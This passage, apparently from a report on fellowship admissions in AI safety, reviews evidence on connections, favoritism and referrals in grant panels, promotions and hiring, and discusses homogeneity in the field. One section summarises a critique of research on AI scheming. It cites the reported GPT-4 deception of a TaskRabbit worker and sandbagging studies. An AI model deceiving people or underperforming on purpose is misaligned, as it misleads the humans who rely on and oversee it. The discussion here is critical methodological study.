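The MATS data don't show whether mentors knew more about applicants with safety referees or just favored them. Economists have studied the same question in grant panels, promotion committees and hiring, where samples are far larger and it is sometimes random whether an acquaintance evaluates a candidate.

### Telling information from favor

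A tie can raise an applicant's score because the selector knows more about her, or because the selector adds a bonus that has nothing to do with her quality. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, a paper they revised in June 2026, model the two effects for candidates who face a promotion jury. In simplified form:

score without a tie = f + v

score with a tie = f + v + s + B

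The value of the candidate's file is f, which an outside researcher can estimate too. The jury also sees things the researcher can't, such as how well the candidate spoke, and these make up v. If a jury member knows the candidate, the jury adjusts its opinion by s and may add a favor, B. The adjustment averages zero across candidates, since the extra information can be bad as well as good. The favor is the same for every connected candidate.

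Suppose the jury promotes everyone whose score is above zero, and v follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails). The chance of promotion is then:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(f + B) ÷ σ))

Without a tie, the favor B is 0 and σ is 1. The more a tie reveals, the higher σ becomes. For a tie, the table uses made-up values of 0.5 for B and 1.5 for σ.

| Candidate's file | No tie | Favor only | Information only | Both |
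|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (f = −2) | 12% | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Borderline (f = 0) | 50% | 62% | 50% | 58% |
| Strong (f = 2) | 88% | 92% | 79% | 84% |

Favoritism would help every candidate who knows a juror, whereas information about the candidates would help those with weak files and hurt those with strong ones, because good news can add little to an 88% chance while bad news can lower it a lot. If candidates with excellent records do worse when they know someone on the jury, the jury is probably learning about them through the connection.

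This test is hard to use in a very selective program. With the same made-up values, an applicant who has a 5% chance without a tie would have an 8% chance with the favor alone and a 12% chance with the information alone. Both effects help her, and few applicants have files strong enough for the two to work in opposite directions. Better information alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the twofold one between MATS applicants with and without safety referees.

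Researchers have found several ways around the problem. Some measure the quality of all applicants, including those rejected, and check whether decisions follow quality more closely when the selector knows the applicant's work. Others compare how well successful candidates with and without ties do later. Bramoullé and Huremović fit curves like those in the table to the decisions alone. All of these methods work much better when chance determines who has a tie, because people with connections usually differ from people without them. In hiring, an experimenter can also employ everyone who applies, so that the selector's choices don't affect the comparison.

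### Grant panels at the National Institutes of Health

Panels of working scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) analyzed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, the agency's main research grant. Li called an applicant *related* to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

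Reviewers cite good scientists more, so comparing related and unrelated applicants would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar research records, but permanent members had more influence, partly because each gave the initial assessment of eight to ten applications, compared with one or two for each temporary member. The proposals Li compared were about equally good, so the main difference was how much influence the related reviewers had.

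Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for an R01 must already have substantial results, and they often publish the proposed work even if they aren't funded. Li matched application titles to articles that the same scientist published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations these articles later received.

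Each additional permanent panel member whose work was related to an applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, an advantage that did not depend on the proposal's quality. Improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation would have raised the applicant's chance by the same amount. But panels were also better at judging work close to their own. An extra 100 future citations was associated with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding for applicants whose work was related to a permanent member's, compared with 0.67 points for other applicants.

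To weigh the two effects, Li simulated what would have happened if panels had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The panels were biased, but removing that bias along with their expertise would have made their choices slightly worse. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

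Before any adjustment, each related permanent member was associated with a 3.3-point higher chance of funding, almost five times Li's final estimate. Most of this apparent advantage arose because related applicants were better scientists. Differences in applicant quality probably also explain part of the gap at MATS.

Relatedness also mattered less than which panel an applicant got. On a typical panel, a proposal one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to win funding, and ignoring relatedness would have lowered that increase to 4.7%. On the best quarter of panels, the increase was at least 13.3%, and on the worst quarter, better proposals were less likely to win. Some of those panels may have deliberately helped new investigators, whose work attracts fewer citations.

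The NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. Li's result therefore applies to reviewers who know an applicant's work, and it can't show what would happen if the NIH let friends vote.

Even among reviewers who know only the work, the direction of the bias is uncertain. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals closer to their own expertise. According to the abstract on the Innovation Growth Lab website, the pattern did not fit the idea that evaluators were protecting private interests. Specialists may notice more flaws. By contrast, Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study of more than 40,000 research abstracts in which academic candidates were more likely to be selected if their research resembled that of a committee member, regardless of the quality of their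 publications. An applicant who works on a mentor's own topic may therefore be judged more harshly or more favorably.

### Promotion committees drawn by lottery

Closer ties are easier to study in Spain, where conflict-of-interest rules had little effect. Between 2002 and 2006, academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. Ministry officials drew the members by lottery from all eligible evaluators in the discipline. Evaluators were supposed to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but only 22 of the 832 professors assigned to judge their own doctoral students did.

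Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used the lottery to study about 31,700 applications in 967 exams, which around 11% of candidates passed. They compared candidates who had the same expected number of acquaintances on the committee but, by chance, got different numbers. For example, if two candidates' thesis advisers are both in the lottery and only one is drawn, chance determines which candidate has her adviser on the committee.

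| Candidate's tie to a committee member | Gain in chance of promotion | Gain relative to the average | Later research of those promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or coauthor | 9 points | 78% | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points | 35% | Weaker |
| Weak tie, such as having sat on a thesis committee together | 2 points | 19% | Stronger |
| Indirect tie, such as a shared coauthor | None detected | – | – |

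Being one standard deviation above average in publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees all at once added about 7 points, and having an adviser or coauthor on the committee added at least as much. As at the NIH, the unadjusted comparison exaggerated the effect. In that comparison, candidates for full professor who faced their adviser or a coauthor were three times as likely to pass as those with no connections.

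Zinovyeva and Bagues then looked at the successful candidates' research over the following five years. Those who had passed with an adviser, coauthor or colleague on the committee did worse than other successful candidates. This is stronger evidence of favoritism than a difference in averages usually is, because the lottery made connected and unconnected candidates equally good before selection. A fair committee that knew more about the connected candidates should have chosen better among them. Since their average was lower, the committee must have held them to a lower standard, at least for research.

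The committee might have valued other qualities that only close acquaintances could see, such as teaching or a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains such a large advantage, because publications were the most important factor in a survey of 1,294 eligible evaluators. The connected candidates' research before the exam, which the committee could see, was also weaker.

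Candidates who passed with a weak tie went on to do better research than other successful candidates. The difference was only marginally significant overall, but among new associate professors each weak tie was associated with research that was a quarter of a standard deviation better. Someone who once examined a candidate's thesis knows the candidate's work and has less reason than a close contact to do them a favor. As at MATS, though, evaluators could still have slightly favored these candidates even though they did better on average. The published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), says only that weaker links "may improve the efficiency of the selection process".

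Bramoullé and Huremović checked these conclusions without using data on candidates' later research. An earlier version of their paper, Bramoullé and Huremović (2018), reports that both strong and weak ties informed committees about candidates for associate professor, while only strong ties brought favors. For full professor candidates, it found no sign that ties informed committees, and both kinds of tie brought favors. By that stage a candidate's record is long and public, so an acquaintance has little to add.

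The 2026 revision extends the analysis to academic promotions in Italy, where 37% of candidates succeeded, and to the promotion of provincial leaders in China. Connections led to favoritism in all three countries and at every rank, but they gave selectors information only at the associate professor level, in both Spain and Italy. The method assumes a particular distribution for what the jury sees and the researcher doesn't, and that favors are unrelated to at least some of a candidate's characteristics. Still, its findings about where favoritism occurred match those from candidates' later research records, an approach with different weaknesses.

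### Hiring through employees

When employees refer someone for a job, they are often endorsing that person as well as suggesting them. Pieper et al. cite estimates that firms fill 30% to 50% of their openings through referrals.

*The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill et al., 2013) examined personnel data from nine large call-center, trucking and high-tech firms. Referred applicants were about as skilled as others, both in traits the firms could see, such as schooling, and in traits they couldn't, such as cognitive ability. Firms were still more likely to hire them. Referred workers were also less likely to quit, so the preference may not have been mere favoritism.

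Referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, except that referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. Pieper et al. report that Burks and colleagues estimated 21% to 39% more profit from referred workers than from others. Since everyday productivity was about the same, much of this difference must have come from referred workers staying longer and costing less to recruit. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, also lists lower turnover as a possible benefit of referrals and is less sure about higher productivity.

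Referred workers can have similar skills to other hires and still stay longer if the employees who refer them know whether they would like the job. *The Value of Hiring through Referrals* argues that referrals mainly benefit firms by helping them find people who suit a particular job. For example, a cousin might know that an applicant hates driving at night, which a test of ability wouldn't reveal.

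Data from firms cover only the people whom firms chose to hire. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this problem with three experiments in an online labor market. They hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired everyone who applied, referred or not (Pallais 2014, an earlier draft). The experiments involved 1,266 people, including those who made the referrals, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*.

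Referred workers performed better and were more likely to keep working, even compared with others whose profiles looked the same, so the referrals contained information that the profiles did not. This is the cleanest evidence that a personal recommendation can predict performance, because employers' preferences did not affect who got the work.

Another possible explanation is that referred workers try harder to avoid embarrassing their friends. In one experiment by Pallais and Sands, workers tested an airline's flight website by answering questions about it every other day for 12 days. According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers randomly assigned some referred workers to a version of the experiment designed to minimize the referrer's influence. They found no evidence that concern for the referrer, or for the referrer's standing with the firm, made people work harder.

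Referred workers performed particularly well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. Some of the benefit of a referral therefore comes from the two working together, and would disappear if the employer put the new worker on another team.

Lower turnover also comes partly from the act of asking employees for referrals. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programs in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain, and attrition fell by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the fall came from non-referred workers, who stayed longer in stores with the program than in stores without it. The best-supported explanation was that workers liked being involved in hiring.

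### Letters of recommendation

The references that fellowships collect are more like academic letters than employee referrals. Applicants choose who writes their letters, and NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) lists other reasons to expect little from them. Many people refuse to write a letter if it would be weak, and the contents may depend more on the writer's personality than on the applicant's ability.

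*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined the existing studies of how well letters predict grades, performance ratings, research output and completion of a degree. Letters had modest predictive value, and much of their content overlapped with grades and test scores. They did add some information about whether a student would finish the degree, which depends a good deal on motivation and is hard to predict from a transcript. As with employee referrals, the people who know an applicant seem to be most useful for predicting whether she will stick with the work.

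*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* tested 76 features of 437 letters at one medical school and found that seven were associated with how students had done by graduation. Chance alone would produce about four such associations. Three of the seven remained after adjusting for college grades and admission test scores. Students were more likely to join the medical honor society if a letter rated them "the best" among their peers or came from an employer or supervisor, and more likely to finish near the bottom of the class if a letter contained anything that wasn't positive.

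With so many features tested, even these three could be partly luck, but they make sense. A supervisor has seen the student work, a ranking against peers is harder to inflate than an adjective, and criticism stands out when nearly every letter is positive. The first two also fit what AI safety employers say they look for, a comparison from someone who has worked with the candidate.

### What applies to a short fellowship

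Most fellowship applicants are at an even earlier stage than the Spanish candidates for associate professor. They have few publications, and a selector who has seen them do research may know a great deal that the application doesn't show. Committees in both Spain and Italy gained information from ties in this situation, so it would be surprising if mentors learned nothing from ties. But at that stage the committees also did favors for candidates they had ties to.

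The Spanish results are most worrying for the closest ties. A mentor ranking a former student or coauthor is much like a professor judging his own doctoral student. But mentors have more reason to be careful, because they have to supervise the people they pick, while a Spanish evaluator could promote a weak candidate and never supervise him. Organizers who admit a friend for someone else to supervise, and referees who praise a friend, have much less reason to be careful, so the Spanish committees are a better guide to what they might do.

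A mentor who picks someone she has already worked with may also get the benefit that Pallais and Sands found when referred workers joined their referrers. Not having to learn how to work together helps a lot over ten or twelve weeks. But if the program is meant to identify people who will do well elsewhere, this benefit will make the fellow look more promising than she is.

Lower turnover is the most consistent benefit in the hiring studies, but it matters less to a short program because few fellows have time to quit. It would matter more if acquaintances could also predict who will still be working on AI safety in five years. The findings on degree completion give some reason to think they can. But finishing a degree is a different decision from changing careers, and nobody appears to have tested such predictions for fellowships.

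Both effects of ties are harder to avoid in a field with few experts. In Spain, candidates in smaller disciplines could expect about 0.14 advisers or coauthors on their committee, compared with 0.09 in larger disciplines, and twice as many weak ties. Having an adviser or coauthor on the committee also helped candidates more in smaller disciplines. AI safety is much smaller than most academic disciplines, and a mentor in a specialty such as interpretability may know a large share of the people qualified to judge an applicant's work.

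Any of these studies would be difficult to repeat with fellowship data. Li's approach requires a measure of quality for rejected applicants, and most people applying to a fellowship have no nearly finished research to publish. The approach of Bramoullé and Huremović requires ties that arise by chance, but applicants choose their own referees. A study that followed the fellows would need many of them. Among Spain's associate professors, a weak tie made a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be a substantial effect. If about 37% of fellows had a safety referee, as in the MATS cohort with ratings, a program would need around 540 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For MATS, that means four or five cohorts, all rated in the same way by people who had not selected the fellows.

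## How reliance on ties can make a field more alike

The people a program admits in one round affect who applies in the next, because they tell friends about the program, write references and sometimes return as mentors. An advantage that looks modest in a single round can therefore build up over several.

### An illustration with invented numbers

In this example, "insiders" are people who already have ties to the AI safety community. Suppose they make up 30% of those who find a program on their own, and the program admits them at 2.5 times the rate of outsiders. From the second round on, the previous cohort refers 40% of the applicants. Insiders mostly know other insiders, so 80% of the people they refer are insiders. Outsiders refer people who resemble those who find the program on their own, so 30% of the people they refer are insiders.

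These numbers are illustrative. The 2.5 falls between the two ratios for safety referees at MATS (2.7 before correcting for missing references and 2.2 after), but having a safety referee is narrower than being an insider. The other numbers aren't based on data.

If s is the insider share of the last cohort, then from the second round on:

insider share of applicants = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × (0.80s + 0.30(1 − s)) = 0.30 + 0.20s

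If p is the insider share of applicants, then:

insider share of people admitted = 2.5p ÷ (2.5p + 1 − p)

| Round | Insiders among applicants | Insiders among people admitted | Insiders among people admitted, if both groups had equal admission rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 52% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 63% | 36% |
| 3 | 43% | 65% | 37% |
| Eventually | 43% | 65% | 37.5% |

The insider share levels off because 60% of applicants still come from the open pool each time. The last column shows that even a selector who gives insiders no advantage will select a higher share of them than the open pool contains, because referrals have changed who applies.

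Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change | Insider share eventually settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Equal admission rates | 37.5% |
| Insiders admitted at 1.5 times the outsider rate | 50% |
| No referrals | 52% |
| Last cohort refers 80% of applicants | 80% |
| Half of the people insiders refer are insiders | 57% |
| Insiders are 15% of the open pool | 49% |
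| Outsiders, once admitted, refer as insiders do | 71% |

The admission advantage has the largest effect. Alone, it raises the share from 30% to 52%, while referrals alone raise it to 37.5%. Together they raise it to 65%, an increase of 35 percentage points, which is more than their separate increases combined.

The last row describes a program that brings outsiders into the community, as many of these programs intend. Those fellows make friends in the field and then refer them, so the next round of applicants contains more insiders than it would if the fellows had only their old friends to refer.

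Even if insiders get in more often because they are better prepared, and every decision is defensible, the cohort would still be 65% insiders. Showing that mentors judge applicants fairly therefore doesn't answer the complaint that a field is becoming narrower. A high insider share doesn't prove the complaint right, though, since insiders can disagree with each other about a great deal.

### Inequality without a biased employer

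*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) models this process more fully for jobs. Employers in the model don't care which group a worker belongs to. Each firm has one retiring worker, who refers one member of the next generation. The firm sees how good that person is and either hires them or picks someone at random from a pool of people whom nobody referred and people whom other firms have already turned down.

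A firm that would otherwise hire from the pool takes a referred worker who is better than the pool's average. Because the pool includes workers whom firms have already rejected, its average is lower than that of all workers. Someone slightly below the overall average can therefore get a job through a referral, while better workers without one depend on chance.

Whether a gap between two groups lasts depends on *homophily*, the tendency of people to know and recommend others like themselves, and more exactly on whether it is balanced. Suppose both groups had jobs in proportion to their numbers. If each would then receive its proportional share of referrals, an existing gap eventually closes, provided that firms still hire from the pool. Otherwise it never closes completely. In the illustration above, insiders would receive:

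0.80 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.45

Insiders therefore receive 45% of referrals but make up 30% of the people. To offset insiders referring each other, outsiders would have to give only about 9% of their referrals to insiders, and few will refer insiders so rarely after spending three months in a program full of them. If referrals were balanced in this way and both groups were admitted at equal rates, the insider share would return to 30%.

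Concentrated referrals also lower output. Employers learn nothing new from a second referral for the same person. If referrals are distributed at random and average one per person, 37% of people get none. If half the population averages 1.5 and the other half 0.5, 41% get none. Firms then know about fewer people and fill more jobs with workers whom nobody has vetted, so even an employer with no interest in fairness would have a reason to want referrals spread more widely.

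The model also explains how observers can overrate insiders. Employed insiders are more likely than employed outsiders to have been vetted, so they are better on average, even when insiders and outsiders as a whole are equally able. Anyone who judges the two groups by the people already hired will conclude that insiders are more talented. MATS could make this mistake if it saw that fellows with safety referees get slightly higher ratings and assumed that everyone with such a referee is stronger.

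The gap between groups is harder to close if workers must pay for their own preparation before they know whether anyone will refer them. In one example, a worker who invests has a 90% chance of becoming productive. When the investment costs 1% of what a productive worker produces, the gap closes in the long run. At 7.5%, the disadvantaged group stops investing and the gap becomes permanent, even with balanced referrals. An outsider deciding whether to spend her weekends on a safety project is in a similar position, because the project helps her only if someone who can refer or admit her looks at it.

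Bolte and colleagues prove that a small, one-time increase in the disadvantaged group's employment usually raises both that group's employment and total output in every later period. Larger increases can temporarily backfire. When referrals are spread more widely, more rejected workers end up in the pool, and firms then accept weaker referred workers, most of whom belong to the favored group. Bolte and colleagues also find that employers do better if they can see which people in the pool have never had a referral and try them first.

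In the admissions illustration, using equal admission rates for a single round would have only a brief effect. The insider share would fall from 65% to 43% in that round, then rise to 61% in the next and almost 65% in the one after. It would recover quickly because insiders would again be admitted at a higher rate, and because most applicants don't depend on the previous cohort for a referral.

A fellowship with an open application also treats strangers better than the firms in this model do. Those firms pick one person blindly from the pool, whereas MATS scores everyone who passes its first screen. The model better describes hiring after a fellowship, where a large but uncounted share of jobs seems to go to people the employer already knows.

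### How fellows become referees, mentors and advisers

Before summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Many of those roughly 350 people could now act as safety referees. Some alumni also return to choose fellows, as Arthur Conmy did. Alex Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor within one round.

Alumni value what they gained from this network. When a 2025 MATS survey asked how the program had helped them, 24 respondents named professional connections and 21 named a reference from a mentor. Improved skills came first with 32, followed by a stronger resume with 30. The commentary wrongly says that respondents named skills less often than connections. People who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, and MATS doesn't report how many answered this question, so the ranking is more informative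 than the counts.

The same people have sometimes controlled access to further support. In 2024, admission to the extension that follows the main program depended on endorsements from mentors, independent funding (generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund), and research plans evaluated by selected alumni and contractors. According to MATS, 36 of the 50 fellows who applied (72%) got in. This was not a high barrier, but mentors, alumni and an EA funder all controlled the same step.

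MATS also relies on people in the field to choose its mentors, because its staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety. In its account of the winter 2024–25 round, MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it selects advisers, who help select mentors, who select fellows. The 87 prospective mentors together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80.

MATS listed roughly 100 possible advisers and invited 30. The 12 who accepted came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers. They rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, declared conflicts of interest and mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. The median application had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more and chose among those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to counter any remaining bias in its group of advisers. It also gave extra attention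 to advisers who specialized in neglected research areas when considering applicants in those areas.

| Research area | Prospective mentors | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (theories of how agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
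| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Prospective mentors in interpretability were the least likely to get in, even though six of the 12 advisers worked on it, as many as worked on control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm) and attempts to provoke bad behavior. This suggests that advisers didn't simply favor their own subjects. Either the advisers judged their own subject more strictly, or MATS limited the number of mentors in a crowded field. But when a prospective mentor works outside all the advisers' fields, nobody on the panel is well placed to recognize good work there.

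The panel changed slowly. All ten advisers who had let MATS publish their names advised again for summer 2025, when MATS added at least five more. One of the ten was Neel Nanda, who also mentors. Another was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo, and its staff have since been among the mentors. A single organization can now include a founder who went through MATS, an adviser on MATS mentors, a mentor and a referee. None of this suggests that anyone behaved badly, and the advisers are an obvious choice for expert opinions.

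MATS at first kept the advisers' names private so that they would rate people honestly. A reader objected that knowing how many advisers worked on which subject gave outsiders almost nothing to check. MATS later published most of the names, which helped, though outsiders still can't see how anyone voted.

### Clustered research agendas

Transformer, a publication about AI, criticized this closeness in late 2025, arguing that a small, homogeneous community was doing much of society's preparation for advanced AI and that research was gathering in a few clusters instead of diversifying. The publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, so in this case at least, dependence on that donor did not prevent criticism of the field.

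Its main example of clustering is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complained that newcomers ignored its conferences and rediscovered its methods. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave simpler reasons for the attraction, writing that "there is free pizza", that students need advisers, and that funders need people to fund.

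Interpretability was prominent at MATS, where 52% of the presentations in one earlier cohort featured it. By winter 2024–25, only 23% of fellows worked on it, and Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work in 2025. The field can evidently move away from a fashionable subject, and popularity alone doesn't show that the subject was a poor choice. The complaint about rediscovered methods is better evidence of a problem, because it concerns time lost through not knowing people in neighboring fields.

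MATS chooses some mentors for variety, which is the most direct reply to the charge of clustering. It also says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, and it opened two new tracks for autumn 2026. But a cohort could cover all five areas in the table and still be made up of people with similar backgrounds, who had read the same forum for years and shared most of its assumptions about how AI will develop.

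### Groupthink and research on scheming

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a more specific warning in July 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

In early studies of sign language in apes, a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised their animals almost as children wrote down the most impressive episodes and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Funding for the research collapsed soon after he found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realizing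 it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the scheming literature, including reliance on anecdotes and missing control conditions. In one well-known example, GPT-4 reportedly deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. In another example, researchers studying "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) told models to give wrong answers and found that they did, which could simply show that models follow instructions. Apparently, none of the main papers Summerfield and colleagues discussed had been formally peer reviewed at that point.

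They linked these problems partly to who was doing the work. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expected very powerful AI soon and worried about it, which created a risk of groupthink. The critics wanted better methods because they took the danger of scheming seriously, and they did not argue that it was impossible.

Their examples of weak methods are convincing, but they don't establish how much the authors overlapped or whether closer groups wrote weaker papers. The weak methods could have other causes. Any new field has few established tests, and researchers who fear a danger may see too much of it whether or not their friends agree. The ape researchers overinterpreted signs because they were fond of the animals and hoped for fame, and neither motive depends on belonging to a single social circle.

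The history also suggests that insiders can correct a field. Terrace had once hoped that Nim would interpret for other chimpanzees in the jungle, and he had data and access that an outside skeptic would have lacked. The UK AI Security Institute also has ties to the field, since it supplies mentors to MATS. In both cases, people close to the research produced the criticism, which suggests that a field needs members who are willing to test its favorite results at least as much as it needs outsiders.

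### Speed and the cost of outside review

People who defend the field's closeness usually cite speed first. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is very long by the standards of leading AI companies. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little patience for that delay. Peer review in computer science also has problems, such as overworked reviewers who use chatbots to do their reviews. Posting results online gets them to other researchers immediately, and forums such as LessWrong can produce more detailed discussion than a journal does.

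This argument is a good defense of publishing quickly, but a weaker one of recruiting from a narrow circle. Sharing drafts and messaging friends privately saves weeks, and Altair's preference for people he already knew saved him the work of vetting strangers. MATS, by contrast, spends months on applications anyway, and reading an outsider's form takes about as long as reading an insider's.

Researchers also keep to themselves for reasons other than lack of time. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to give three reasons: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Bringing in a few people from other fields would fix the second problem and might change some minds about the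 third. Someone who runs an AI safety program, commenting on the Transformer article, agreed that the field put too much weight on fast progress.

Shared concepts also save time. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, sympathizes with people who are tired of explaining why one can't simply unplug a dangerous AI. But if everyone must accept the same reading before joining, the field becomes more uniform, and its members are more likely to make the same mistakes. The essay attributes part of the field's uniformity to the small number of people who had recently drawn attention to the subject. If that is right, the field should become less uniform as people arrive by other routes, unless admissions keep favoring the original one.

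### Distance from neighboring fields

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers were on AI safety or on AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. The study reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If collaborators were paired at random, about half would.

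The method partly produces this result. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so a joint safety paper pushes both coauthors toward the safety label. More than half of the authors in the network had done work with keywords from both fields, and the published percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded these authors or assigned them to one side. Another of the paper's measures shows a smaller gap. Five or fewer coauthorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

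Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far AI safety and AI ethics papers engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% of a collection of 3,555 papers as disengaged. Much of this must be ordinary specialization, since a paper about fairness in lending has no particular need to discuss scheming. Among the few papers that did engage, AI safety papers were more likely than AI ethics papers to look for common ground.

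They also give a reason not to push the communities together. Separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis might dilute both. Differences between the fields could then make up for uniformity within each, as long as some people read work from both. Neither study examined admissions, and people in both fields choose their coauthors mostly by subject, so the figures don't show that referrals caused the separation.

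### Outside experience and trust

The evidence for the complaint that the field undervalues outside experience is weaker. The clearest case is the organization that put researchers in charge of operations, with poor results. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which summarizes interviews with people in the field, lists insularity and too little independent thought among the mistakes interviewees mentioned most often. The interviewer chose people partly for their differing opinions, so the list doesn't show how common these views are in the field.

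*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* reports that Holly Elmore suspected rationalists of being insular on purpose so that they could work only with people who saw things their way. One reader who went through the interviews point by point was undecided about this because it didn't match their own experience.

Trust within the group can also be misplaced. *Against EA community received wisdom*, one writer's opinion piece, argues that effective altruists should put little trust in the movement's leaders or its forum, and faults the community's answers to questions about experience and peer review. The Spanish promotion exams are better evidence of misplaced trust, because committees passed close associates who went on to do weaker research. Those evaluators were established academics in ordinary universities, so the danger isn't unique to EA.

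Defenders of AI safety can use the same evidence. Academia relies on advisers, coauthors and famous departments, and academics marry each other often enough that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one city is known as the "two-body problem". Other philanthropies also favor particular institutions. An AI safety program that replaced EA contacts with letters from well-known professors would exchange one network for another. Still, two narrow routes into a field bring in more kinds of people than one does, if each route favors different people.

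### What variety adds to research

The worry about correlated mistakes has a simple mathematical form. Suppose N people each estimate something, such as how likely a safety method is to work. Their errors have the same variance, and any two people's errors have correlation c. The variance of the group's average error is then:

variance of the average = variance of one person × (c + (1 − c) ÷ N)

Averaging the judgments of 100 people removes 99% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 69% if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, the hundred people are together about as accurate as three independent ones. Adding another hundred with the same correlation would barely help, but lowering the correlation to 0.1 would make the original hundred about as accurate as nine independent people.

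This assumes that the newcomers are as accurate as the people already there. A newcomer whose errors are independent but very large can make the average worse. Research also involves more than averaging opinions. One team with the right idea may be enough, and variety makes it more likely that some team tries it. Nobody has measured c for AI safety. Two members of the same EA group may disagree about nearly everything, and two outsiders trained in the same computer science department may share blind spots.

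Studies of other sciences give the idea some support. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined the references of 17.9 million papers and found that those combining mostly conventional pairings of sources with a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. The result supports choosing people who know a field well and bring something from elsewhere, but not filling a team with people new to the subject.

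*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) examines what happened after eminent life scientists died early. Their collaborators published less in the deceased scientist's area, while scientists who had never worked with them published more, drew on different earlier work and wrote an unusually large share of highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter while the leading figure was alive. This is closer to the worry about AI safety because it concerns a network around a few prominent people, though the fields studied are much older and larger.

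Both studies use citations to measure quality, and neither examines how a training program chooses people. They are about variety in knowledge and professional circles, and community membership is a poor measure of both. A physicist who has read LessWrong since school may bring more new knowledge to a project than a machine-learning graduate who has never heard of it.

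## Admissions rules that keep the information and limit the favor

Programs can control when selectors learn about a personal tie to an applicant, how they record it and what they do with it. Banning ties from admissions altogether would lose what former supervisors know about applicants, and would probably be impossible in a field this small. Most of the evidence on rules for handling ties comes from outside AI safety.

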